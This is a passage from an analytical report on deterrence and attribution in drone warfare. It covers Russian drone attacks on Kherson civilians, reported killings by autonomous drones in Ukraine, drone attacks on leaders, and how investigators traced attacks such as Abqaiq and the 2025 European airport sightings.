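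Historians know that fear of retaliation affected decisions about gas in the Second World War because they can read what Churchill's advisers wrote and what Hitler's chemists told him. The equivalent papers from Kyiv, Tehran, Delhi and Islamabad will stay closed for decades, if they survive. Until then, the best available clue is whether an attacker stopped when it plainly could have gone further. In April 2024 Iran declared the matter closed after a single night. India and Pakistan halted after four days with most of their forces unused. In both cases the attackers still had a great deal to lose. Ukraine since 2022 and Iran in March 2026 were already suffering most of what their enemies could do to them short of nuclear attack, and threats had much less effect on them.

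## Case records: drones used against individual people

States have mostly used drones against one another's refineries, ships and air bases. A small drone with a camera also lets its operator pick out, follow and kill one person. No government can credibly threaten war over one such death, so any restraint on the killer has to come from fear of a smaller punishment or from the difficulty of the killing itself.

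### The attacks on Kherson

Russian troops captured Kherson, a Ukrainian city on the right bank of the Dnipro river, in 2022. That November they withdrew across the river, where they were still close enough to reach the city with short-range drones. People there call the drone attacks that followed a "human safari", according to Euromaidan Press (2025). The most careful account is *They are hunting us* (2025) by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in March 2022 to investigate violations in the war.

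The Commission found that from July 2024, Russian operators on the left bank systematically attacked civilians in Kherson and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of river. They mostly flew commercial camera drones that their units had adapted to drop explosives. They attacked pedestrians, cyclists, buses, taxis and ambulances. The Commission found no soldiers or military equipment nearby in the cases it investigated. In December 2024 a drone killed a 67-year-old man on his bicycle 100 metres from his home in Antonivka. His wife stayed with his body from 9:30 in the morning until four in the afternoon, when the morgue's staff were able to reach it.

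Almost 150 civilians had died by May 2025. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 dead and 1,405 injured between June 2024 and 10 March 2025, or about one death every two days and five injuries a day. Few attacks killed anyone. In August 2024 the provincial governor reported that about 3,300 drone attacks in thirty days had killed seven people and injured 112. Many of those drones were presumably aimed at soldiers, but the deaths occurred one or two at a time.

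The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine interviewed 91 residents, read over 600 Telegram posts and examined more than 300 videos, establishing where 124 of them were filmed. It identified victims in the videos, spoke to them and to witnesses, and collected death certificates and medical reports. Russia does not recognise the Commission and answered none of its questions, so the Commission could not corroborate Russian claims that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in the province.

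The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian forces had committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians, and that whoever published the footage had committed another, an outrage upon personal dignity. The attacks were so widespread and regular that the Commission inferred an official policy behind them and called them murder as a crime against humanity. It found that their main purpose was to spread terror. That October, its *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* concluded that Russian authorities had coordinated actions, including the drone attacks, to drive civilians out. By then the affected area stretched over 300 kilometres, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (2025), and Saudi Gazette (2025) reported more than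 200 dead in three regions. The investigators had by then gathered about 500 videos and 226 interviews, according to Babel's *UN report*.

Those responsible have faced very few consequences. The Commission identified the formations involved, Russia's 18th Combined Arms Army and its Dnepr group of forces, and some of their commanders. In May 2025 it knew of no step by the Russian authorities to stop the attacks. A Telegram channel with 50,000 subscribers, officially registered in Russia, was posting videos of the attacks almost every day. By then the International Criminal Court had issued warrants against President Putin and several of his commanders over deported children and strikes on the power supply, but none over the Kherson drones. The court also has no police who could arrest a drone pilot inside Russia. The Commission's latest findings are on other subjects, power stations and trafficked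 recruits, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026).

The attacks at Kherson were easy to attribute because channels close to the drone units published the evidence. But Ukraine had little further punishment to threaten, since it was already fighting Russia with nearly everything it had. It could not sensibly reply in kind either, because most of the civilians within reach on the opposite bank are Ukrainians living under occupation. In the condition for deterrence set out earlier, *a* was close to one, but *r* was close to zero for any punishment beyond what Russia was already suffering in the war. Ukraine was left with denial, and Kherson now has tunnels that shield people from drones.

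Kherson is arguably the worst place to look for deterrence, because Russia had already invaded Ukraine. But it does show what drones make possible once deterrence has failed. A Russian gunner who shells a city can tell himself that he was aiming at a barracks, but the drone operators at Kherson watched their victims on a screen and attacked them anyway. The attacks went on for months, and the operators' supporters set the footage to music.

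### Counting attacks beyond Ukraine

In August 2026 a drone attacked a man selling vegetables at a market in Kherson. *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026) includes the footage and a new database that maps such attacks worldwide. Faine Greenwood, who has followed the development of small drones closely since 2022, compiles it from publicly available material. The database covers the deliberate use of small, short-range drones against civilians, which Greenwood judges to have become "exponentially more common since early 2024".

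A database built this way includes only attacks that leave behind a video, a post or a news story, so it will miss some, and more in some places than in others. Around Kherson the attackers supply the videos themselves, but in much of Sudan or Myanmar the phone network is often down and survivors have good reason to keep quiet. An increase in the count may partly reflect more filming and more searching. A short clip may also not show whether the operator knew that the victim was a civilian. The database does not cover long-range drones, which can kill dozens of people in one strike. Like a historian's list of drone raids, it includes only attacks that were carried out, so it can't show how many attacks were prevented by fear.

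Greenwood attributes much of the spread to imitation. Russian and Ukrainian fighters have spent four years publicly posting videos, software and advice, and some now share their experience with other countries and armed groups. If that is right, impunity in one war can weaken deterrence in the next, because anyone thinking of copying the Kherson crews can see whether those crews have been punished.

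Non-state armed groups have also used drones against individual people. In July 2024, a grenade from a drone killed a ten-year-old boy at a football pitch in El Plateado, in south-western Colombia, where guerrillas who rejected the country's peace agreement were fighting the army. Such guerrillas already risk prison or death, so the threat of punishment for one more killing does little more to deter them.

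Greenwood emphasises protecting people who live under drones, and criticises aid organisations that give no advice on surviving drone attacks for fear of giving bad advice. That fear has some basis, because Greenwood has seen sound advice become dangerous after the technology suddenly changed. In one story, possibly apocryphal, a Ukrainian drone factory puts out a cookie with each new design, and the design is out of date by the time the cookie is stale.

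### The first killings by autonomous weapons

A person chose the victim in every Kherson attack that the Commission describes. Two reports in 2026 described deaths in which software made the final choice of victim. In an earlier claim, a UN panel wrote in 2021 that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used autonomous weapons against retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The panel did not show that any of these weapons had killed someone without an operator.

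The earlier of the two cases became public on 10 June 2026, roughly two years after it happened. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian forces launched ten drones near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked Russian soldiers with no human input into the final decision. People therefore chose only where and when to attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports at least two deaths and quotes the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy on how the weapon works: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area.

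Kokhanovskyy is the only source for the claim, and as a drone developer, he may profit from a reputation for being first. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons able to select and engage targets without human involvement. That position counts against his claim but also lends it some credibility, because he had something to lose by contradicting his own government in wartime.

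The evidence from Zaporizhzhia, another city in southern Ukraine, is better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station there and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation, which found that operators had sent the drone to that station and that its software selected the target itself on the last stretch of the flight. The software had apparently been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building, missed the tanks and blew up beside the victims.

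Investigators inferred from physical evidence that the drones in the attack were autonomous. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones carried cameras but no antenna for contact with an operator, and none of the about six drones was transmitting. They contained small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the code and see which kinds of object the software would attack. Nvidia recognised its product in the newspaper's photographs.

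Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. They showed the reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper published no picture of the one that killed the three civilians. Still, the evidence is consistent, and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the July attack.

| Case | What people chose | What software chose | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kherson, since July 2024 | The area, the victim and the moment | Nothing, in the cases on record | The attackers' videos and 91 interviews |
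| Near Bakhmut, about mid-2024 | The area and the launch | Which soldiers to hit | One drone developer's account |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The petrol station | What to hit there, apparently propane tanks | Wreckage and code that Ukrainian experts examined |

The drone at Zaporizhzhia counts as an autonomous weapon under this report's definition, but its software was not searching for people. All three victims died because it crashed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, and points out that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". International criminal law generally requires intent, so he thinks a commander is unlikely to face trial for deaths that were unforeseeable and unobserved. Other lawyers hold that whoever launches such a weapon remains responsible for what it does. The operators also chose to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in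 a city, and the software does not explain that choice.

At Kherson, the proof of intent came from the drones' video. An autonomous drone may send no video, and Small Wars Journal warns that without operator logs or footage it is much harder to check whether an attack was lawful or establish who was responsible. The readable code at Zaporizhzhia was a partial substitute because it showed what the designers meant the weapon to attack, but better security would have made the code unreadable. This uncertainty is about which person to blame, however. Nobody doubted that the drone was Russian, and a victim can punish the state that sent a drone without knowing what its software was programmed to target.

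Russia faced condemnation, according to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026). Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was "horrified" and wanted an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. Days later the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line". Ukraine has also been testing software that picks its own targets, in Russian-occupied Crimea, and by late August nobody had reported deaths from those tests. Any taboo on autonomous killing like the one Tannenwald describes for nuclear weapons will have to form while both sides in the largest current war are trying out the weapons.

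### Attempts on leaders

Drone attacks on heads of government should be the easiest of these attacks to deter, because a head of government is the one individual whose killing might well start a war. On 4 August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, while he was speaking at a military parade in Caracas on live television. They injured seven soldiers but not Maduro. A little-known group of dissident soldiers claimed the attack. Maduro blamed Colombia's outgoing president, Juan Manuel Santos, whose government denied it.

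Maduro's government responded by arresting people in Venezuela, among them the opposition legislator Juan Requesens, and did not attack Colombia. Fernando Albán, an opposition councillor, died in the custody of the intelligence service that October. In 2022 a court sentenced 17 people to prison, some of them for 30 years. The government did punish people, and harshly, but it is doubtful that this deters further attacks, because many Venezuelans believed that the government was using the attack to jail its critics. As in the model of Baliga and colleagues, someone who expects to be blamed whether or not he attacks has less reason to refrain.

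Early on 7 November 2021, explosive drones attacked the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi. Guards shot down two, and a third hit the house and injured several of his security men. Kadhimi escaped almost unhurt. Nobody claimed the attack. Armed groups with ties to Iran had been disputing their parties' losses in the recent election, and Iraqi officials privately told reporters that such groups were responsible. The Iranian general who dealt with the armed groups flew to Baghdad and said Iran had nothing to do with it.

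Kadhimi said he knew who the attackers were and would expose them. He called for calm and his government held an inquiry, but he left office a year later without anyone having been publicly held to account. In this case he probably lacked resolve more than knowledge. The militias had seats in parliament and tens of thousands of armed men, many of them on the state payroll, so moving against them risked a civil war over an attack that had killed nobody.

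On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general, outside Baghdad airport, and the United States announced that it was responsible. Five days later, after warning the Iraqi government, Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. The missiles killed no one, but over 100 Americans suffered brain injuries. The same night an Iranian air-defence crew, expecting an American reply, shot down a Ukrainian airliner that it had mistaken for a threat, killing all 176 people on board. Both governments then stopped their attacks.

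American officials had defended the killing as a way to restore deterrence. Two months later, rockets killed two American soldiers and a British one at a base north of Baghdad, and Washington blamed a militia that Iran supported. Iran had fired missiles in retaliation for one man's death, which shows that the threshold for retaliation can be low when the victim is important enough. But the response was mild enough for Washington to tolerate, and the people who died on the night of the missile strike were not involved in the dispute.

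### Many small deaths, and the case for precision

The Caracas and Baghdad attacks each came close to killing a nationally known figure. Most victims are people like the cyclist in Antonivka. Their deaths add up, but no single death forces a response, as with the hundred small attacks in the earlier example. Drones took well over a year to kill more than 200 people across three Ukrainian regions. At Ghouta, sarin killed several times as many people in a single night, and the United States prepared to strike Syria in response.

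A threat to retaliate for the total number of deaths also requires someone to count them, decide which ones to include and persuade others that the count is right. In Kherson, this took prosecutors, a UN commission and 91 interviews, and the commission published its findings ten months after the systematic attacks began.

The longest campaign of killing chosen people by drone took place in Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. Between 2004 and 2018 the United States carried out about 430 strikes there, mostly with large remotely piloted aircraft. Using press reports and other sources, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated that the strikes killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people, or six to nine per strike, and that some 400 to 970 of the dead were civilians. Pakistani governments protested but never came close to threatening war. The case is weaker evidence about deterrence than these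 totals suggest, though, because Pakistan let American drones use one of its air bases for years and welcomed the deaths of some of the militants.

The opposite argument, that a weapon able to strike one person may spare everyone around him, usually starts from the same campaign. If the alternative was an air raid or a ground offensive, the drones may well have saved lives. In July 2022 an American drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, on a balcony in Kabul, and American officials said that nobody else died. Heavy bombs dropped on the house would almost certainly have killed members of his family. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) notes that some experts extend the argument to AI weapons with no human involved, which they consider safer, while the Red Cross firmly opposes such weapons.

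Accuracy helps only if the attacker has identified the right person. In August 2021 another American drone in Kabul hit the car its operators were aiming at, but they had mistaken an aid worker for a bomber. They killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Kherson is a harder case for the argument, because the drone operators there could clearly see whom they were attacking.

Precision also affects how often people attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomb on a house kills its target and four others, while a small drone kills only the target. Switching to drones then reduces total deaths only if the attacker strikes less than five times as often as before. He has reasons to strike more often, since each drone costs less, risks no pilot and causes less outrage. Sparing bystanders also gives the victim's side less reason to retaliate, which makes attacks harder to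 deter. Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether the drones now in use reduce deaths overall.

### Governments and their own people

The deterrent threats discussed so far all come from someone the attacker does not control, such as a rival state or an alliance. A government that kills its own citizens usually faces no such threat. In January 2022, during the Ethiopian government's war with rebels in the northern region of Tigray, a drone strike on a camp for displaced people at Dedebit killed more than 50 people, according to aid workers. Human Rights Watch found that three drone strikes by Burkina Faso's army in 2023, on two markets and a funeral, killed at least 60 civilians. In Haiti, a drone attack on a gang in September 2025 killed at least eight children in the capital.

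Burkina Faso and Haiti said they were fighting armed groups, and these strikes may have been reckless attacks rather than deliberate massacres. But no foreign government threatened to retaliate for any of them. Ethiopia's drones reportedly came from Turkey, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which had sided with the Ethiopian government.

Citizens of a democracy can at least go to court, though that may not help much. The father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda preacher, sued to stop the US government from killing his son. A federal judge dismissed the case in December 2010, partly because he thought the question was for the elected branches of government. In September 2011 an American drone killed al-Awlaki in Yemen, though no court had tried him.

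Deterrence between states can increase the danger to people threatened by their own rulers, because it also protects those rulers. In 2011 NATO bombed Libya's army after Muammar Gaddafi threatened the rebel city of Benghazi. He had given up his nuclear programme eight years earlier, and North Korea's government has since cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. If Choussat is right that fleets of drones would let rogue states threaten distant cities, a future ruler like Gaddafi might be able to deter such an intervention without a nuclear weapon.

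A government's own forces have sometimes stopped it from killing its people by refusing to take part. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to seize the Russian parliament building, which crowds of unarmed civilians were defending, but the commandos of the KGB's Alpha group would not storm it. The coup collapsed the next day. Such refusal is a form of denial, and drones weaken it because a government that uses them needs fewer people to obey.

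## Case records: finding out who sent the drones

People in Kherson and Zaporizhzhia knew which army's drones were attacking them because Russia had already invaded. When a drone explodes in a country at peace, or in a war with many armed groups, the victim has to work out whom to punish. This problem rarely arises in nuclear deterrence, so the comparison between the two weapons depends partly on how easily investigators can trace a drone.

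### Why a nuclear attack is hard to hide

Satellites detect the heat of a long-range missile's engines at launch and show where it took off, so the victim usually knows which country fired it before it lands.

A bomb that arrives by truck or ship gives no such warning, and investigators would have to study what it left behind, which is called nuclear forensics. Uranium and plutonium each come in several varieties, or isotopes, and the mixture depends on how the material was made. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* describes using this "isotopic fingerprint" to trace a bomb's material to a particular reactor, enrichment plant or mine. As early as September 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days of the explosion, before Moscow had announced anything.

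Investigators can trace nuclear material by its fingerprint only if they have samples to compare it with, and the library of samples from other countries has gaps. A match also identifies whoever produced the material, who may not be the attacker. In 2005 American officials told allies that North Korea had sold uranium to Libya, but the Washington Post then reported that North Korea had supplied it to Pakistan, and that Libya had obtained it from Pakistan. Theft would cause the same confusion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff"* (2013) considers a group stealing its material more likely than a government giving a bomb away, and puts the world's stock of highly enriched uranium at about 1.39 million kilograms. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) warned policymakers against relying heavily on forensics to deter countries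 from supplying terrorists.

The short list of suspects helps investigators trace a nuclear attack more than chemical analysis does. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and very few others have enough material to make one.

Drones offer investigators some of this help. No satellite system watches for small drones as others watch for missiles, though radar sometimes tracks them. Wreckage can be very informative, but it often identifies the makers of the parts rather than the sender, because many drones contain parts that anyone can buy. The UN's experts on Yemen found that Houthi drones contained engines and electronics from several industrialised countries, according to The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report*. A drone's range also helps narrow the list of suspects, which is short for a drone that can fly 1,000 kilometres but very long for one that can fly only five.

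### How often investigators name the attacker

The best evidence that large attacks rarely stay anonymous comes from terrorism. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press asked whether a government could give terrorists a nuclear bomb and escape blame. No government has ever done this, so they studied ordinary terrorist attacks instead. Their sample was more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. The data came from the Global Terrorism Database, which researchers compile from public reports.

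| Attacks in the sample | Share traced to a group |
|---|---|
| Killed 0 to 4 people | 40% |
| Killed 100 or more | 73% |
| Killed 10 or more, in the United States or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

According to Lieber and Press, the pattern arises because governments spend more on finding the culprit after a worse attack, and press their informers, allies and suspects harder. In *The Sham of All Fears*, a summary for a political science blog, and in the discussion below it, Press adds that the United States had firmly attributed the 11 September 2001 attacks to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them. He thinks the debate in Washington focuses too much on forensics and too little on ordinary intelligence work.

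The 97 per cent figure is based on only 37 attacks. If the true rate were 88 per cent, a result of at least 36 out of 37 would still occur about one time in twenty. This uncertainty is a small concern because an 88 per cent rate would also deter most people.

A reader of the summary raised a bigger concern by asking how many of the attributions relied on the attackers' own claims. Terrorists often want credit for an attack, but a government that sends drones in secret does not. To use an invented figure, if attackers had truthfully claimed half of the attacks that killed 100 or more people, an overall attribution rate of 73 per cent would mean that investigators solved only 46 per cent of the others. Those unclaimed attacks are the ones that resemble a secret attack by a state.

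The rates also measure only how often investigators identify the group, not its sponsor. Lieber and Press argue that the sponsor would be easy to find after a nuclear attack, because a government would trust a bomb only to a group it knew well, most groups have one or two sponsors, and Pakistan was the only sponsor with a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one. A government that hands over drones takes a much smaller risk, so it can be less choosy about which groups it supplies. If investigators name the group 73 per cent of the time and can tie it to its sponsor in 80 per cent of those cases, the sponsor faces a 58 per cent chance of exposure. For an attack that kills fewer than five people, the same calculation gives 32 per cent.

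Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, found the argument persuasive but wished that Lieber and Press had also asked what deters governments from giving terrorists other kinds of weapons. Leah also thought a group with a sponsor to protect would gain something by keeping its attacks too small to provoke a devastating response. Nearly all drone attacks so far have been that small. The figures therefore support the argument for calm about drone attacks that would kill hundreds, but do little to support it for the small attacks that actually happen.

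### Who made it, who launched it, who ordered it, and who can prove it

If police find an Austrian-made pistol beside a body, that isn't evidence that Austria was behind the killing. They still have to find out who fired it and whether someone paid the shooter. Even when they are sure of both answers, they may not be able to convince a jury, especially if their best evidence comes from an informer they can't call as a witness.

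News reports about drone attacks often don't distinguish between who built a drone, who launched it, and who ordered the attack. "Iranian drone" may mean that Iran built it, that Iranians launched it, or that Iran's government ordered someone else to launch it. The difference matters because retaliation can deter only the people who launched the drone or ordered the attack from doing it again. A government that needs its allies' help or its parliament's consent must also be able to show them what it knows.

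### Khmeimim, January 2018

During the night of 5 January 2018, 13 small drones carrying homemade bombs attacked two Russian bases in Syria, ten at the Khmeimim air base and three at the naval base at Tartus. According to the Meir Amit Center's *A series of attacks against the Russian bases in Hmeymim and Tartus* (2018), the Russian defence ministry said its forces shot down seven and took control of the other six, and that none reached its target.

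Russia therefore had excellent evidence, including several nearly intact drones. TASS reported that by 10 January Russia had named the village they took off from, in a rebel-held part of Idlib province. The ministry said it had recovered the flight routes from the drones. Unnamed military sources told the newspaper Kommersant that the rebel group Ahrar al-Sham was probably responsible, citing "partial proof". No group claimed the attack, and the Meir Amit Center, an Israeli institute, thought Ahrar al-Sham's role still needed checking.

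Russia's account of who had helped the rebels kept changing. On 8 January the ministry hinted at a country with advanced satellite navigation, which was widely taken to mean the United States. The Pentagon denied involvement and pointed out that the technology was on open sale. On 11 January a Russian general said that the explosive could have come from several countries, but named only Ukraine. *#PutinAtWar*, by DFRLab, a research group that checks official claims, notes that he offered no concrete evidence and that journalists had found homemade drones for sale in an online market used by Idlib's rebels. Also on 11 January, President Putin said Russia knew who was behind the raid and "how much they paid", but he named nobody and ruled out only Turkey (Defense News' *Russian military shows drones it says came from Syria raid* (2018)).

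Russia may have had reasons to stress foreign help. An attack on the base on 31 December had killed two soldiers, and a source told the Wall Street Journal that the briefings served to distract from the base's weak defences. A victim's account of an attack isn't neutral evidence, because it is less embarrassing to be hit by a capable foreign enemy than by a few rebels with drones made of plywood and tape.

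Within about a week, Russia announced that it had killed the attackers with guided artillery, according to The War Zone's *Russia Says it Blew Up Terrorists Behind Syria Drone Attacks*. It also wrote to the heads of Turkey's army and intelligence service, asking them to control the armed groups that answered to Turkey, but it did not accuse Turkey of ordering the attacks. Neither step stopped the attacks, and Russia reported shooting down dozens more drones near Khmeimim that year.

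### Abqaiq and Khurais, September 2019

On 14 September 2019, 25 drones and cruise missiles struck an oil-processing plant at Abqaiq and an oil field at Khurais in eastern Saudi Arabia, temporarily halving the country's oil production. The Houthis claimed the attack within hours. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Iran the same day, and Iran denied it.

The evidence was the wreckage of the weapons, their range and the direction they came from. Four days after the attack, the Saudi defence ministry displayed the wreckage and said the weapons were Iranian and had come from the north. Yemen lies to the south. A Saudi spokesman called the attack "unquestionably sponsored by Iran" but said investigators were still looking for the launch site (Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Aramco Attack Sponsored by Iran*). On 23 September, nine days after the attack, France, Germany and Britain said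 in a *Joint statement by the heads of state and government* (2019) that Iran was responsible and that there was "no other plausible explanation".

The UN took much longer. In December 2019 its officials said they could not yet confirm that the weapons were Iranian. In January 2020 its panel of experts on Yemen found that the Houthis had not launched the attack (RNZ 2020). The panel estimated that the drones could fly at most 540 to 900 kilometres and the missiles 700 to 800, but Houthi territory was at least 1,000 kilometres from both targets, according to the Washington Institute's *UN Exposes Houthi Reliance on Iranian Weapons*. The panel did not accuse Iran. In June 2020, nine months after the attack, the UN concluded that the weapons or their parts were of Iranian origin. *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action remains best way*, the UN's briefing to the Security Council, reported that some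 components in the wreckage had been exported to Iran in 2016 and 2018 (DiCarlo 2020). Iran's foreign minister replied that the Americans had forced the UN to use forged documents, according to the International Crisis Group.

The UN had by then identified the weapons' maker and cleared the Houthis, but it had not said who launched the attack. In a February 2020 note, the United States nevertheless cited the finding about the Houthis as support for blaming Iran (Iran Watch's *Media Note on the United Nations Yemen Panel of Experts Report*). This inference is reasonable up to a point. Suppose an analyst had first put the probability of guilt at 50 per cent for the Houthis, 40 per cent for Iran and 10 per cent for an Iraqi militia. Clearing the Houthis raises Iran to 80 per cent and the militia to 20. The militia was a real possibility, since some American officials had suggested a launch from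 southern Iraq. Saab (2022), in *Trump Didn't Kill the Carter Doctrine*, states as fact that Iran fired from its own territory, and most analysts agree.

The governments with the best intelligence were sure within days that Iran was responsible, but they did little in response. Pompeo called the strikes "an act of war", and President Trump announced new sanctions (CSIS). The United States sent more troops to Saudi Arabia and, officials told Reuters, carried out a secret cyber operation against Iran (South China Morning Post's *US launched cyberstrike on Iran after attack on Saudi oil facilities*). No government bombed Iran. Trump stressed that Iran had attacked Saudi Arabia and not the United States, and the European statement that blamed Iran also called for talks.

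Saudi Arabia had reasons to stay vague about who attacked its oil facilities. The BESA Center's *Attack on Saudi Oil Facilities Puts US Commitments to the Test* (2019) cites the political scientist Austin Carson, who suggested that an ambiguous Iranian role would spare Saudi leaders from having to look strong. A formal accusation would have led people to ask why they weren't retaliating. According to the paper, punishing Iran would also be difficult if a militia had carried out the attack, because blaming a supplier for what its clients do would mean blaming the United States for Saudi bombing in Yemen.

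### The Kremlin, May 2023

Early on 3 May 2023, two small drones exploded over the roof of the Kremlin's Senate building, where the Russian president has his official residence. They did little damage, and Putin was elsewhere. That afternoon his office called the attack a Ukrainian attempt to kill him. The next day his spokesman said Washington had chosen the target.

Russia published no evidence for either accusation. Ukraine denied any involvement, the United States denied giving orders, and the Institute for the Study of War thought Russia had probably staged the attack to rally its own people. Three weeks later, American officials told the New York Times that a Ukrainian special military or intelligence unit was probably responsible. They relied partly on intercepted conversations in which Ukrainian officials said they thought their own side had done it. The U.S. intelligence agencies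 had low confidence in this view and did not know which unit it was or whether President Zelensky had known.

In this case the finding made almost no difference to the response. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, demanded the "physical elimination" of Zelensky, and drones that hit Odesa the following night carried the words "for the Kremlin". But Russia had already sent thousands of missiles and drones at Ukraine, and it kept sending them. By the end of the month more drones had hit apartment buildings in Moscow. Russia did not need proof to retaliate, and it had no new punishment it was willing to use.

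### Airports and bases in Europe, 2025

On the night of 9 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones flew into Poland during a raid on Ukraine, and Polish and Dutch aircraft shot some down. Poland had wreckage and radar tracks, so it named Russia by morning. Russia said it had no plans to hit Polish targets, and Trump suggested the incursion might have been a mistake. The dispute was about whether anyone had ordered the drones across the border.

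The sightings that followed were much harder to explain. On 22 September reports of drones closed Copenhagen airport for about four hours, and Oslo's airport closed too. Over the next few days people saw drones at several other Danish airports and near a fighter base. Munich's airport shut on two nights in early October. In November people reported drones at Brussels and Liège airports, and at the air bases at Kleine-Brogel in Belgium and Volkel in the Netherlands. Both bases are widely believed to store American nuclear bombs.

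The evidence was mostly sightings, with some radar data and a few blurred videos. Dutch troops fired at drones over Volkel but recovered nothing. Denmark's prime minister called the Copenhagen incident the most serious attack yet on the country's infrastructure and did not rule out Russian involvement, but her defence minister said there was no evidence of a Russian link. Germany's chancellor suspected that Russia was behind many of the flights. Russia denied involvement, and Putin joked that he would not do it again. French forces boarded an oil tanker that had been near Denmark at the time, but its captain was charged with refusing to obey the navy, which was unrelated to the drones.

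By the end of 2025 no government had publicly proved who was responsible for any of these closures, and in many cases nobody had proved that there was a drone. The Dutch newspaper Trouw and the website Dronewatch reviewed about 60 of the reports that December and found firm evidence of drones in only a few. Frightened people mistook aircraft, stars and police helicopters for drones, and the Danish police received hundreds of reports after the Copenhagen closure. Drone sightings also disrupted about 1,000 flights at London's Gatwick airport in December 2018. The police arrested an innocent couple, later paid them £200,000, and never charged anybody.

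Governments responded with better protection. Denmark banned civilian drone flights for a week around a European summit, allies lent one another equipment and crews, and Germany moved to let its army shoot drones down. Governments could not punish anyone without knowing who sent the drones. Even if they had known, punishment would have been a difficult choice, since the drones had injured nobody and the main suspect had the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

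### Could AI make attribution impossible?

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by researchers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, gives the clearest argument that tracing attacks will get harder. It lists the inability to name an attacker with confidence as one of four ways AI might cause deterrence to fail, and it warns about hard-to-trace cyberattacks and slow-acting germs. Somebody might also use AI to spread false information about who was responsible for an attack.

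An armed drone arrives at a known place and time and usually leaves wreckage, whereas a germ can spread for weeks before anyone notices an attack. With drones, false information is a bigger danger than missing evidence, and attackers have spread it without AI. The Houthis falsely claimed to have hit Abqaiq, and the UN took almost four months to reject the claim publicly.

Forgeries will probably make it harder to prove who sent the drones than to find out. An intelligence service that intercepts a conversation itself knows where the recording came from, but a foreign parliament or a sceptical public has to take that on trust, which will be harder once anyone can produce a convincing fake with AI. Iran called the documents in the Abqaiq case forgeries in 2020, when good forgeries still took some skill to make. But AI may also help analysts sift radar records, videos and intercepts, so its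 net effect on attribution is uncertain. The Los Alamos paper says only that AI might change the calculation, and Lieber and Press's data end in 2008, long before these developments.

### Was the weak link knowledge or will?

| Case | Maker | Who launched it | Who ordered it | Could anyone show it to others? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khmeimim, 2018 | Probably rebels | Rebels in Idlib, group unconfirmed | Russia claimed to know and named nobody | Launch site only | Artillery strike, letters to Turkey |
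| Abqaiq, 2019 | Iran | Probably Iran | Probably Iran | Maker, after nine months | Sanctions, troops, cyber operation |
| Kremlin, 2023 | Not public | Probably a Ukrainian unit | Unknown | No | Nothing distinct from the war |
| European sightings, 2025 | Mostly unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | Defences only |

Abqaiq is the clearest case of governments lacking the will to retaliate, because those that could have done so were convinced within nine days of who was responsible. The drone sightings in Europe are the clearest case of failing to identify the sender. At Khmeimim, Russia quickly found who launched the drones, and perhaps who backed them, but chose good relations with Turkey over a public quarrel.

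A government's willingness to retaliate and its certainty about who attacked also affect each other. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, one defender retaliates only when more than 75 per cent sure. If a terrible attack tripled what it gained from retaliating, being 25 per cent sure would be enough. If a trivial attack cut that gain to a fifth, it would need to be 95 per cent sure. Governments that are reluctant to fight therefore ask for more proof, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether their doubt is sincere. The Wilson Quarterly repeats Lieber and Press's question whether Israel, after a nuclear attack by Hezbollah, would spare Iran because of lingering doubts about its role. Obviously it would not. After the attack on Abqaiq, which killed nobody, doubts about the launch site were a good enough reason to wait.

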